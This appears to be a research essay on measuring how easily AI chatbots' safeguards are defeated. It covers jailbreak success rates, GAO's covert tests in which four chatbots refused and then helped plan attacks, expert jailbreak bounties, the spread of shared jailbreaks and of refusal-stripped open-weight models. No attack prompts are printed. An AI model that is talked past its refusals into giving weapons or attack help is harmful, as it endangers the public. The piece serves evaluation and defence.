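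In practice, tries are rarely independent. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every request works about once in 50 tries, or that 2% of requests always work and the rest never do. In the second case, only 2% of requests succeed even after 50 tries each. If half the requests work 4% of the time and the other half never work, about 44% succeed after 50 tries. When requests differ in this way, the formula overstates how often the safeguard fails.

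Users also learn from refusals, which can make later tries more likely to succeed than the first. The company may be learning too, and if it bans the account after ten tries, a 2% chance per try gives the user only an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. The formula is best used for a rough estimate before running the repeated tries, and the measured result should then replace it.

Repeating requests also magnifies grading errors. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the grader wrongly marks 1% of its replies as successes. After 50 tries at each request, almost 40% of the requests will appear to have succeeded at least once. A novice has a similar problem, because they have to pick the right one out of 50 replies, several of which may be fluent but wrong.

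Researchers should report the number of tries per request, what they cost, and how many messages each conversation took, because the same success rate can require very different amounts of a person's time. For example, fifty conversations of five messages each come to 250 messages. At two minutes a message, a person typing by hand would need more than eight hours, while a script could send them all unattended.

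Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported in July that researchers at the technology company Cisco had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, with success rates of up to 88%. This is good evidence that safeguards can fail in a short conversation, which takes very little effort. A test that sent only one message per request would have missed whatever the later turns obtained.

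Cisco's finding is weaker evidence about novices. Security researchers steered the conversations, and even a short conversation can take skill to plan. The 88% is a maximum, so it does not give the rate for a typical model. Information about biological weapons can range from history to laboratory detail, and the danger depends on which the grader accepted. The rate would also be far more worrying if it measured first attempts rather than the best of many. Cisco sells security products and stands to gain if customers distrust the safeguards built into models, which is a reason to look closely at the grading but doesn't make the finding wrong.

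### Comparing models with experts

Capability benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They measure whether a model can answer accurately enough to help, whereas attack success rates concern whether it will answer. The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the three most common public benchmarks in AI companies' biological risk assessments, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

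SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation, which works on preventing pandemics, built the test. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Removing the searchable questions makes the test a better guide to marginal risk than StrongREJECT, whose requests were designed to be answerable from the internet.

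In the version Zhang and colleagues used, test-takers must pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Someone who guessed true or false for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000. Low scores are therefore normal, even for specialists. SecureBio gave virologists questions in their declared specialties, and they averaged 22.1%.

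OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models and found that o3 did twice as well as the experts on the questions without images. The top score on those questions more than quadrupled among models released between November 2022 and April 2025.

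Those scores date from spring 2025, and the companies have since replaced all three models, so the scores are better treated as a lower bound on what the best models can do now. Zhu and colleagues included the text-only questions in their 2026 experiment. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 with lengthy reasoning did better on those questions than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

The claim that a model "beat 94% of virologists" needs some qualification. The experts could not consult colleagues, whereas SecureBio describes virologists taking a failed experiment to several colleagues for advice. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio thinks models do well partly because they have absorbed the consensus of the field. In a few cases the models consistently disagreed with the key, and the key may have been wrong. The test also covers standard methods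 that virologists use every day for beneficial research, and it leaves out some material that SecureBio judged too hazardous. A high score shows skill at troubleshooting, which would help with both harmful and harmless work.

People often do worse with a model than the model does alone, so a model's score doesn't show how well a novice would do with its help. One reason is that each question gives the model a competent description of the problem, usually with the right picture and a list of possible answers. A novice at a laboratory bench would have to notice that something had gone wrong, work out which details mattered and describe them. The benchmark doesn't test these steps, or whether the novice could recognize a correct answer and carry it out.

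SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take a beginner as far as the problems the test covers, which virologists think people fail to solve without experienced guidance. This is plausible for someone with a biology degree and some practice, but less so for a complete beginner, who may make an early mistake and not discover it until weeks later.

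## Tests by lay participants and undercover investigators

Benchmarks leave out the user, so researchers and investigators have also had people try to get harmful answers from a chatbot. These tests usually have no comparison group working without AI, so they can show that somebody obtained an answer, and sometimes how much effort it took, but they can't measure uplift.

### A classroom and a hacker convention

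*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes an early test in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without scientific training spent an hour finding out whether chatbots would help someone cause a pandemic. By the end, the chatbots had named four potential pandemic pathogens and given general directions for obtaining them. This was good evidence that the safeguards of the time did little to stop a curious beginner. But the students did not have to show that they could follow the advice, and a class using a search engine might have found the same names just as quickly.

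At a public event in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute sessions. They held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or state something false. A crowd that large can find weaknesses that a small team would miss. But it is a poor sample of the public, because people who volunteer to attack chatbots at a hacker convention probably enjoy breaking software and may be good at it. Many of the challenges also involved harms much less serious than those from weapons.

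### Whether experience with AI helps

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people from varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks by hand. Participants often succeeded regardless of their expertise with language models. If that holds generally, skill with AI is a weaker barrier than it is in many threat models, and developers can't assume that people who have never read about jailbreaks will fail to write one.

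The study was too small to rule out a sizeable advantage for experienced users. Even if the 92 participants had split evenly into experienced and inexperienced groups, the true success rates would have had to differ by nearly 30 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Participants succeeded by getting an answer from the model and did not have to put that answer to use, so the study provides evidence about the answer link but little about recognition or execution.

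The products have changed too. Chatbots of that period relied heavily on refusal training, so a user who found wording that avoided a refusal often faced no other barrier. Users of a leading product may now also have to get past filters and avoid an account ban. People are presumably as inventive as they were in 2024, but only newer tests can show how well they do against current safeguards.

### The covert tests of spring 2026

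The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, tested products that the public was using in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18, describes two scenarios that the agency chose after talking to experts: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

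Investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms. MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO picked them using surveys and web-traffic data and considered only US-based products. Choosing by popularity makes sense for studying novices, who will probably try a well-known chatbot first. But it leaves out open-weight models and products with weaker safeguards, so the results don't show the most a determined person could obtain.

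GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and replaced their names with letters. Random assignment kept investigators from giving a platform the scenario it was likely to handle worst. The tests were still not a controlled experiment, because each platform faced only one scenario, so any difference between two platforms could have come from the scenario.

Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users and that the companies did not know about the tests. Secrecy matters because a company that knew which accounts belonged to the government could watch them more closely or exempt them from a ban.

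Each of the four platforms took less than 12 hours to produce information that someone could use in an attack. All four suggested a method and a specific place. Two gave an exact date and time, one gave a season, and one gave no timing. Twelve hours is far less than the two-week minimum that Clymer and colleagues set for an attempt.

Safeguards responded on every platform. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* recounts that both platforms in the bombing scenario refused at first and then complied. One of the platforms in the grid scenario refused to help obtain materials before giving that information too. GAO got past the safeguards with what it calls common bypassing techniques, and it withheld the prompts so that readers could not copy them.

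Some of the safeguards came too late to keep the information from the user. One company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two other platforms removed parts of the chat history, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault. Removing an answer does not stop a user who has already copied it from using it. A late suspension can still help if the company also alerts the police, but it is a measure for catching an attacker. A test that lists it with refusals makes the product look harder to misuse than it was.

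### How GAO checked the answers

Many tests of this kind stop once the chatbot has answered, but GAO also checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one of the experts was a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, told Cybernews that the commander had confirmed the device would detonate.

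GAO judged the plans "largely viable". For safety, it modified some of the checks and left some instructions untested, so its judgement mostly assesses the written plans. According to MeriTalk, GAO also said that the success of a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond what the platforms supplied.

The plans contained errors. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) mentions roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have hidden a target, and IBTimes UK mentions a proposed date on which the expected event was not taking place. Walsh said the bombing plans were free of hallucinations (invented facts). But only the two platforms in that scenario proposed exact dates, and one of those dates was wrong, so he was probably referring to the device.

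A novice could discover a wall by visiting the place, or a wrong date by looking up the event. Mistakes in technical instructions are much harder for an untrained person to spot, and few people planning a bombing can ask an expert to check them. The recognition link requires both that the content be right and that a novice can tell the right parts from the wrong ones. GAO's checks showed only that much of the content was right. The test did not cover execution, and Walsh remarked that a chatbot cannot go to the store for the user.

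### What 300 prompts add up to

According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Walsh also described a conversation with one of the companies about more than 300 prompts GAO had submitted. The company said about a third got benign answers, a third were refused, and a third were redirected towards something less harmful.

Those three thirds leave almost no room for harmful answers, yet GAO got what it wanted. Two likely explanations are that rounding hid a few harmful answers or that the investigators built part of the plan from answers that looked benign individually, or both.

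The measured failure rate of a model's safeguards depends heavily on whether the tester counts responses or attempts. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses, according to IBTimes UK, and FedScoop reports that it found three that fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, the failure rate per response was under 1%, which would make the safeguards look strong. But the safeguards failed in the only attempt GAO made on ChatGPT. The rate per attempt is closer to what matters for accessibility, because a person planning an attack needs only a few good answers and can ignore the rest.

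If investigators sent 300 prompts to one platform in under 12 hours, the same figures imply that they averaged at least one every two and a half minutes and received about 100 refusals. Many curious people would have given up long before that. But each refusal on such a subject was also a reason for the company to review the account. Banning the account after the tenth refusal would have hindered these investigators more than a slightly higher refusal rate.

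### The objections, and GAO's replies

Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline and therefore no measure of uplift. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation.

That reply would be enough if GAO had claimed only that the platforms gave out harmful information, but GAO also claimed that they did in hours what could have taken weeks or months. CBS News quotes the agency as conceding that the details "were not novel" and that many of the specifics are on the internet, so any marginal risk comes mostly from speed and from putting the information together. GAO added that the platforms could raise ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. These claims are plausible, and the biology results of Zhang and colleagues lend them some support, but GAO did not measure how long the work would take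 without the platforms. It could have done so at little extra cost by giving a second team the same scenario, the same 12 hours and only a search engine.

On the number of trials, GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few for statistical significance, that the tests captured one point in time, and that they could not support comparisons among platforms. Four successes in four attempts still carry some information. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of four successes is

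p⁴

which is below 5% whenever p is less than about 0.47. So it would be surprising if investigators like these succeeded in much fewer than half of their attempts on popular chatbots at that time. The calculation assumes that the platforms and scenarios were equally hard, which nobody knows. It also needs a fixed stopping point, because a team that may continue until it succeeds will nearly always succeed, and then the time it took is the only informative result. For a single platform the evidence is far thinner, since one success in one attempt is compatible with almost any rate.

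OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details came from ChatGPT and which came from investigators, outside research or GAO's own analysis. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer from the published results. MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans using outside sources and their own experience as well as the platforms' responses. GAO pointed to its methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack.

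Both statements can be true. Suppose a workable plan needs ten correct elements, and the chatbot supplied eight while the investigators filled in two from experience. The chatbot would have given usable information, but a novice who lacked the other two elements would not have a workable plan, and might not know that anything was missing. An independent reader could check this by tracing every element of each plan to a chatbot response, an outside source or an investigator.

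SpaceXAI objected that GAO had used paid, US-based accounts, which it said had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. The company applies different moderation policies to different users, so the result may overstate what an anonymous user abroad could get. The objection is less reassuring about attackers inside the United States, who can also pay for a subscription. Payment leaves a trail that police can follow, which might deter some of them.

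All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI gave the most specific evidence. It reran the requests on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, including refusals of the prompts behind the three responses it had faulted. Nobody outside OpenAI verified these results.

Even if its result is accepted, a replay is an easy test for a new model, because the investigators had adapted their wording to the old model's refusals and would have done the same with the new one. A replay shows that the old prompts no longer work, but the same people would need to make a fresh attempt to find out whether different prompts would. About seven months passed between GAO's tests and the report's release, so GAO could guard against this objection in future by repeating a small part of its test shortly before publication.

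Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said that it could not verify GAO's findings, and its letter, quoted by Scripps News, asked for more detail so that it could reproduce them. GAO shared findings with the companies on request. GAO was right to withhold the prompts from the public, but outsiders therefore cannot check how difficult the bypass was, which a study of accessibility needs to measure.

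### Can an investigator stand in for a novice?

GAO's investigators posed as ordinary users on the platform, but they still had the knowledge of professional investigators. They had a clear goal, paid time, colleagues to consult, and enough experience to notice when a plan was incomplete. They also had nothing to fear from a refusal, whereas a real attacker might worry that another message would alert the police. GAO noted that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

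In other ways the investigators had a harder task than a real attacker would. A serious attacker may have months, can try every product on the market, and can ask for help in places where a federal employee can't. The investigators also were not allowed to build anything, so they could not learn from a failed trial and then ask a better question.

For the answer link, I think the investigators are a tolerable stand-in for a persistent novice, because they used common bypassing techniques and the 92-person study suggests that people can often find such techniques without much background, at least against older models. They are a poor stand-in for casual users who give up after a few refusals.

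Investigators are mostly poor substitutes for novices in tests of recognition, because these investigators relied on their experience and on experts' checks to do what a novice would have to do alone.

Researchers should not recruit members of the public to collect bomb-making instructions. As a partial substitute, they can use requests that chatbots refuse but whose answers are safe, like those in StrongREJECT (Souly et al.). Lay participants would try to get answers with a time limit and no coaching, while investigators worked on the same requests. If the investigators succeeded in two hours and most lay participants in four, the covert results would need only a modest correction. If most lay participants never succeeded, we could infer very little about them from GAO's 12 hours.

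### Playing a character

Some testers adopt a more specific identity than "ordinary user". In 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested chatbots while posing as teenagers. Such tests show whether a chatbot becomes more careful when a user gives a clear warning, such as saying they are 13 or talking openly about wanting to hurt someone. If the chatbot helps anyway, the failure is worse than one in which a skilled tester hid the purpose, because a real teenager could repeat it without any skill.

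An adult researcher posing as a teenager knows which topics to raise, writes clearly, and steers the conversation towards the harmful request, while an actual teenager may drift off topic or never ask. A persona test therefore shows how a product treats an apparent teenager who asks these questions, but not how many teenagers would ask them.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the persona by sending the same requests with and without it. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 30% of the requests in both cases, the stated age made no difference, and the problem is the general safeguard. If adding the persona lowers the rate to 5%, the product responds well to the stated age, and the remaining worry is users who lie about their age. Testers should also report whether the age was stated in the conversation or registered on the account, since a company may apply stricter rules to minors' accounts.

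Personas matter most when a request can be innocent or harmful depending on who is asking. Surveillance is a good example, and an October 2026 case study examined ChatGPT's use for it. Someone looking for a lost relative and someone stalking a former partner may type the same words. In its response to GAO, OpenAI said that models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another context. Walsh thought that current technology could not work out why someone was asking a question. A tester who states an abusive purpose can check whether OpenAI's rule works when the model has that context, but most stalkers would presumably leave it out.

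A case study also has no denominator, so one user's success shows that the product could help in that instance but not how often it would help others. For surveillance, a grader needs to know whether the answer exposed something about a real person that was hard to find before, and the grader can't judge that from the text alone.

### What a test should record

The disputes over GAO's tests were largely about facts that testers can record during a test. The table lists six of these facts, what is known about each from the covert tests, and what readers could work out from a fuller record.

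| Record | Covert tests of spring 2026 | What more detail would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's skill | Government investigators posing as ordinary users | Separate estimates for people with and without training in the field or in jailbreaking |
| Time | Under 12 hours per platform | The share of testers who succeed within one hour, one day or one week |
| Tries | One test per platform, with over 300 prompts discussed for one company | Success rates per prompt and per attempt |
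| Refusals | On every platform, and about a third of those 300 prompts | The point at which a typical user would give up or lose the account |
| Account type | Paid and US-based | Whether free, foreign or minors' accounts get different treatment |
| Judge of the answer | Outside experts, including a bomb squad commander, plus site visits | Whether untrained users can tell correct answers from incorrect ones |

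The time each tester spends is worth recording, even if the tester fails. If five testers succeed within three hours and five give up after one hour, averaging only the successful testers' times makes the product look easier to misuse than it was. Reporting the share of all ten testers who had succeeded by each hour avoids this.

Neither the tester nor the company should grade the answers. A tester who has spent hours trying to get an answer may be inclined to overrate it, while the company has an incentive to underrate it. Two outside experts could grade each answer independently, without knowing which product it came from, and a lay reader could then mark the parts they would trust. Comparing the lay reader's marks with the experts' grades would give at least a rough measure of how well non-experts recognize good information, without anyone having to carry out the instructions.

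## Expert attacks and how they reach other people

GAO's investigators needed only a chat window and common bypassing techniques. Other attacks require resources or skills that most people lack. An attacker may need a copy of the model's weights (its parameters) to change the model. Retraining a model or sending it hundreds of thousands of messages takes computing power and money, and automating the work takes programming skill. Even an attack typed by hand can depend on long trial and error by someone who knows earlier attacks and can recognize which failed attempts are close to working.

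The person who creates an attack faces all of these barriers, but the people who use it afterwards face only some of them. A programmer has to write a program only once, and the trial and error ends when somebody finds wording that works, but everyone who runs a large model at home has to pay for hardware. So if a tester reports that an attack is "expert-only", it is useful to ask whether the second user would need an expert too.

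### Hours-to-break

Researchers can measure expert effort by timing how long a skilled tester takes to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. On both, an expert found a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

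Part of that difference comes from what other people had already published. On the earlier system, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, while the later system required a new attack. If nobody had posted the weakness, the earlier system might have taken hours too. Hours-to-break therefore depends on public knowledge as well as on the safeguards, and it can fall suddenly without any change to the model.

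The time an attack takes also varies with the kind of request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (Davies, 2025), gave five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A more capable model is not necessarily harder to break. The institute found that scores on a standard science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack, and it attributes most of the difference to the effort companies put into their defences. It found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

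Defences outside biology may have improved since then. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's safeguards against the use of GPT-5.5 for hacking. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks with many steps. Six hours is close to the earlier figures for biology, but the comparison is rough because the models and requests differ.

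Some testers measure the effort of an attack in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every jailbreak attempt, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The novice defined by Clymer and colleagues can spend $30,000, more than twice that amount, so price alone would not stop such a person. The novice would still have to find someone able to turn the money into a working attack.

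The time and money experts spend finding a successful attack are useful for comparing two versions of a product, provided that similar testers put the same questions to both. Like attack success rates, these measures do not show whether a novice could use the answers. One team's time also depends a good deal on luck, since another team might have tried the successful idea much sooner or never.

### A bug bounty and a public challenge

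Anthropic has published the fullest record of experts trying to break one kind of safeguard, its constitutional classifiers. These are filters trained on artificial examples, which a model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for weaknesses they report. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, including experienced red-teamers, academics and motivated newcomers. It offered them up to $15,000 to find one method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

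About 183 people participated actively, which meant sending at least 15 queries and triggering the filters at least three times. They submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. When the graders required the full detail, the most successful tester had answers to six questions across all their submissions.

The filters in this test were too strict for a commercial product, since they would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. That strictness made attacks much easier to block. Other conditions helped the testers, who knew how the system was built and, for most of the programme, could make a submission, learn which answers had passed, and try again.

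Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also reports the results of a public challenge in February 2025. For a week, anyone could try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

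Anthropic counts 339 participants, which is also the number who passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who tried but didn't pass it. If so, the success rate of 1.2% (four of 339) overstates how often people who attempted the challenge succeeded.

In a follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of the filters on eight questions. They call an attack high-risk if it gets more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table also counts universal attacks, which get that much detail on all eight questions.

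| Version | Queries | High-risk attacks | Universal attacks in the programme | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal attacks |
| Filters that read question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal attack |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for the high-risk attacks |
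| Version built for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the high-risk attack |

The last version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so the company no longer had to choose between a strict filter and a usable product. The results also favour it as the hardest version to break, but this is less certain than the table suggests because chance could explain them. If it were no better than the older filters, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

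Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but expert testers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty's results depend on who signs up and how much money is on offer.

### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

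Sharma and colleagues chose the goal with non-experts in mind. Someone who can't check scientific claims needs a method that reliably gives correct answers, and a complicated project needs many such answers. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information were never enough, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting through ten steps would be

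0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or six in 1,000. For a harm that needs only one answer, the same attacker would have a 60% chance. Willison's objection is therefore strong for single-answer harms and weaker for long projects.

An attack gets stronger still if attackers share what they find. At the half-detail standard, four reports answered even the hardest of the ten bounty questions, and more than 30 answered the easiest. No single report answered all ten, but someone who collected all 113 would have had an answer to each. Sharma and colleagues combined each tester's reports but did not treat the whole group as one attacker. The scores may overstate how useful the answers were, because the most successful testers had mainly exploited the grading. Still, a group that trades partial jailbreaks could do much better than its best member.

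### Testers who never succeed

Most participants in a bounty fail. Statisticians call the hours they spent censored times, because each is only a lower bound on how long that person would have needed to succeed.

Suppose that five testers attack a system. Two succeed, after 4 and 8 hours, and three stop after 20 hours without success. The average time of the successful testers is 6 hours, which ignores most of the work. Counting the three failures as if they had succeeded at hour 20 gives 14.4 hours, which is still too low. If every hour of testing has the same chance of producing a break, the best estimate is

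total hours ÷ number of successes = 72 ÷ 2 = 36 hours

The averages of 27 and 33 hours in the Anthropic results cover only people who found something, so they are more like the 6 in this example than the 36.

When nobody succeeds, the formula divides by zero, but the hours spent still give a lower bound. If breaks came at a constant rate of more than three per T hours, T hours would pass without one less than 5% of the time, so the average time to a break is probably at least T ÷ 3. Sharma and colleagues estimate that testers in the bounty spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the bound is about 1,570 hours, or 1,080 at the low end of the interval. They calibrated the estimate on testers' own reports of their hours and warn that it may be too high. The everyday version withstood 1,736 hours, so its bound is about 580 hours.

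These hours are pooled across testers, so they don't show that one person would need 1,000 hours. The bounty averaged about 26 hours for each of its 183 participants, and the public challenge about 11 hours for each of its 339. If a successful attack usually takes a skilled person 30 hours of building on earlier failures, hundreds of people who stop after 11 hours will almost never find it, however many hours they add up to. The formula assumes a constant rate, which rules out this kind of learning. A better record gives each tester's hours separately, along with the longest time anyone kept going.

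The $14,000 on FAR.AI's leaderboard is also a lower bound. Testers had found nothing after spending that much, and the true price could be $15,000 or $1 million. Developers who put such numbers into a safety case should say whether they are lower bounds.

### An expert's hour and a novice's hour

The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the one that took its experts seven hours. It doesn't estimate how much longer, and there may be no meaningful figure. Any multiplier would assume that novices make the same progress more slowly, but many might repeat the same few ideas and never succeed.

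The test conditions also helped the experts. In the public challenge, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged for the whole week, whereas normally it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix any weakness it noticed.

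Other differences would give a real attacker an advantage over bounty testers. Testers could claim their money as soon as they had half the detail, so they had little reason to improve a method that was good enough. A week-long challenge also rules out attacks that take a month. Since some differences help real attackers and others hinder them, and nobody has measured them well enough, the net effect is unknown. Measuring the gap between novices and experts directly would require testing them side by side on the same guarded system.

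### How one person's method reaches others

The discussion so far concerns people who have to find their own jailbreak. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, later users only need to copy it. If an expert spends seven hours on a method and 1,000 people use it, that is about 25 seconds of expert time per user. If the expert spends 100 hours, it is six minutes. Raising hours-to-break from seven to 100 therefore delays the first user considerably but makes little difference to people who copy the method later.

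The 10-minute break was an example of this. A novice who came across the same published weakness might not have needed much longer, although nobody timed a novice.

How much a shared method matters depends on how long it keeps working. Suppose an expert finds a jailbreak on day 0, posts it on day 10, and the company blocks it on day 14. The public has four days to use it. If the company had found the weakness itself and blocked it on day 8, the expert would have had eight days to use it and the public none. Bug bounties pay people to tell the company before they tell anyone else, partly so that the company can block a jailbreak before the public learns of it.

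Widely shared methods also tend to stop working sooner, because the company can read the same posts. A method that passes privately among a few buyers reaches fewer people but may last longer. The most dangerous case for accessibility is probably in between, where a seller hides the method behind a simple service and can replace it when it stops working. The customers then need no skill and never see the jailbreak.

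After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. As with OpenAI's replay of GAO's prompts, a close variant of the attack might still work, so a weakness may persist after its fix is announced.

A study of how expert methods spread could record the following.

| Measure | Chatbot run by its developer | Model that anyone can download |
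|---|---|---|
| Time from discovery to public sharing | Days until somebody posts or sells a working method | Days until somebody posts a copy that no longer refuses |
| Time to patch | Days until the method and close variants fail | None, because existing copies keep working |
| Steps for the user | Messages to send, accounts to open | Files to install, commands to type |
| Price for the user | Subscription, plus any fee to a seller | Free on the user's own machine, or the cost of renting one |
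| Hardware | A phone | Enough memory to run the model |

Hours-to-break measures none of these. Steps and price are the easiest of the five to collect, because a researcher can watch lay users attempt a harmless version of the task.

### Altered open-weight models

An expert can weaken an open-weight model's refusals and share the altered copy, and anyone who downloads it gets a model that refuses less or not at all. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted such copies on a large public model library from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals, whose makers had deliberately weakened a model's refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies (about 2.4 per original) that others had repackaged to run on ordinary computers.

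Making the originals used to require a working knowledge of language models' internals. In November 2025 an automated tool reduced the job to one command. People had made an average of about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and they made about 338 a month over the next four and a half. Roughly 44% of all the originals counted date from those four and a half months. The number of people or groups making them grew from about 640 to more than 1,055.

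The tool explains only part of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the period, the other 46% would still come to about 155 a month, well above the old average. Interest may have been growing anyway, or the tool may have produced some of these other originals too, since 21% of originals carry no sign of how their makers altered them.

Deleting an original does little once other people have copied it. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by others. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. The library later removed one of these accounts, which had published 936 copies. 10a Labs writes that that account's models persist as copies elsewhere, but counting how many people can still download them would provide better evidence than the existence of other distributors.

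For non-experts, the software built on the models probably matters more than the models. 10a Labs found 1,643 public applications that use or recommend an altered model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began before the automated tool existed, while models were becoming much easier to install. The timing suggests but doesn't prove that difficulty of installation limits use more than the supply of models does. About 110 of the applications mention a popular messaging service, where a user with no technical background can chat with an altered model.

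10a Labs judged a quarter of the applications explicitly malicious and called the rest ambiguous. A language model made these judgements in a single pass, and nobody compared them with human judgements. The count of 3,471 is of library entries, and two entries can contain the same model. It also excludes private copies and other libraries, so the true total could be higher or lower.

Not every altered model is dangerous. A 2025 study by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, found that such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so many still refuse some of the time. About 41% of the entries are for models with three to eight billion parameters, which run on a good laptop but contain far less knowledge than the leading systems. Removing a small model's refusals may therefore just give a novice more wrong answers.

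However, open models trail closed ones by only four to eight months, according to a UK AI Security Institute estimate based on outside data. Even if a closed model takes experts hundreds of hours to break, its abilities may therefore stay out of public reach for less than a year, until an open model matches them and someone removes that model's refusals. The institute calls this interval an adaptation buffer and sees strong safeguards on the leading models as a way to lengthen it.

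Developers can also filter an open model's training data to try to keep dangerous knowledge out. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that such filtering was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but might not withstand further training. This barrier, too, may hold only until one skilled person does that training and posts the result.

### Downloadable deepfake models

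Image models show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) identified almost 35,000 variants of open image models that people had adapted to depict a particular real person. Nearly all were on one site, and together they had almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. Of about 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% depicted women. Most of the people depicted were well known, but one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

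A small group made many of the variants. The main site had uploads from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975 variants. Each variant had about 430 downloads on average, so users far outnumbered makers, even if many users downloaded several variants.

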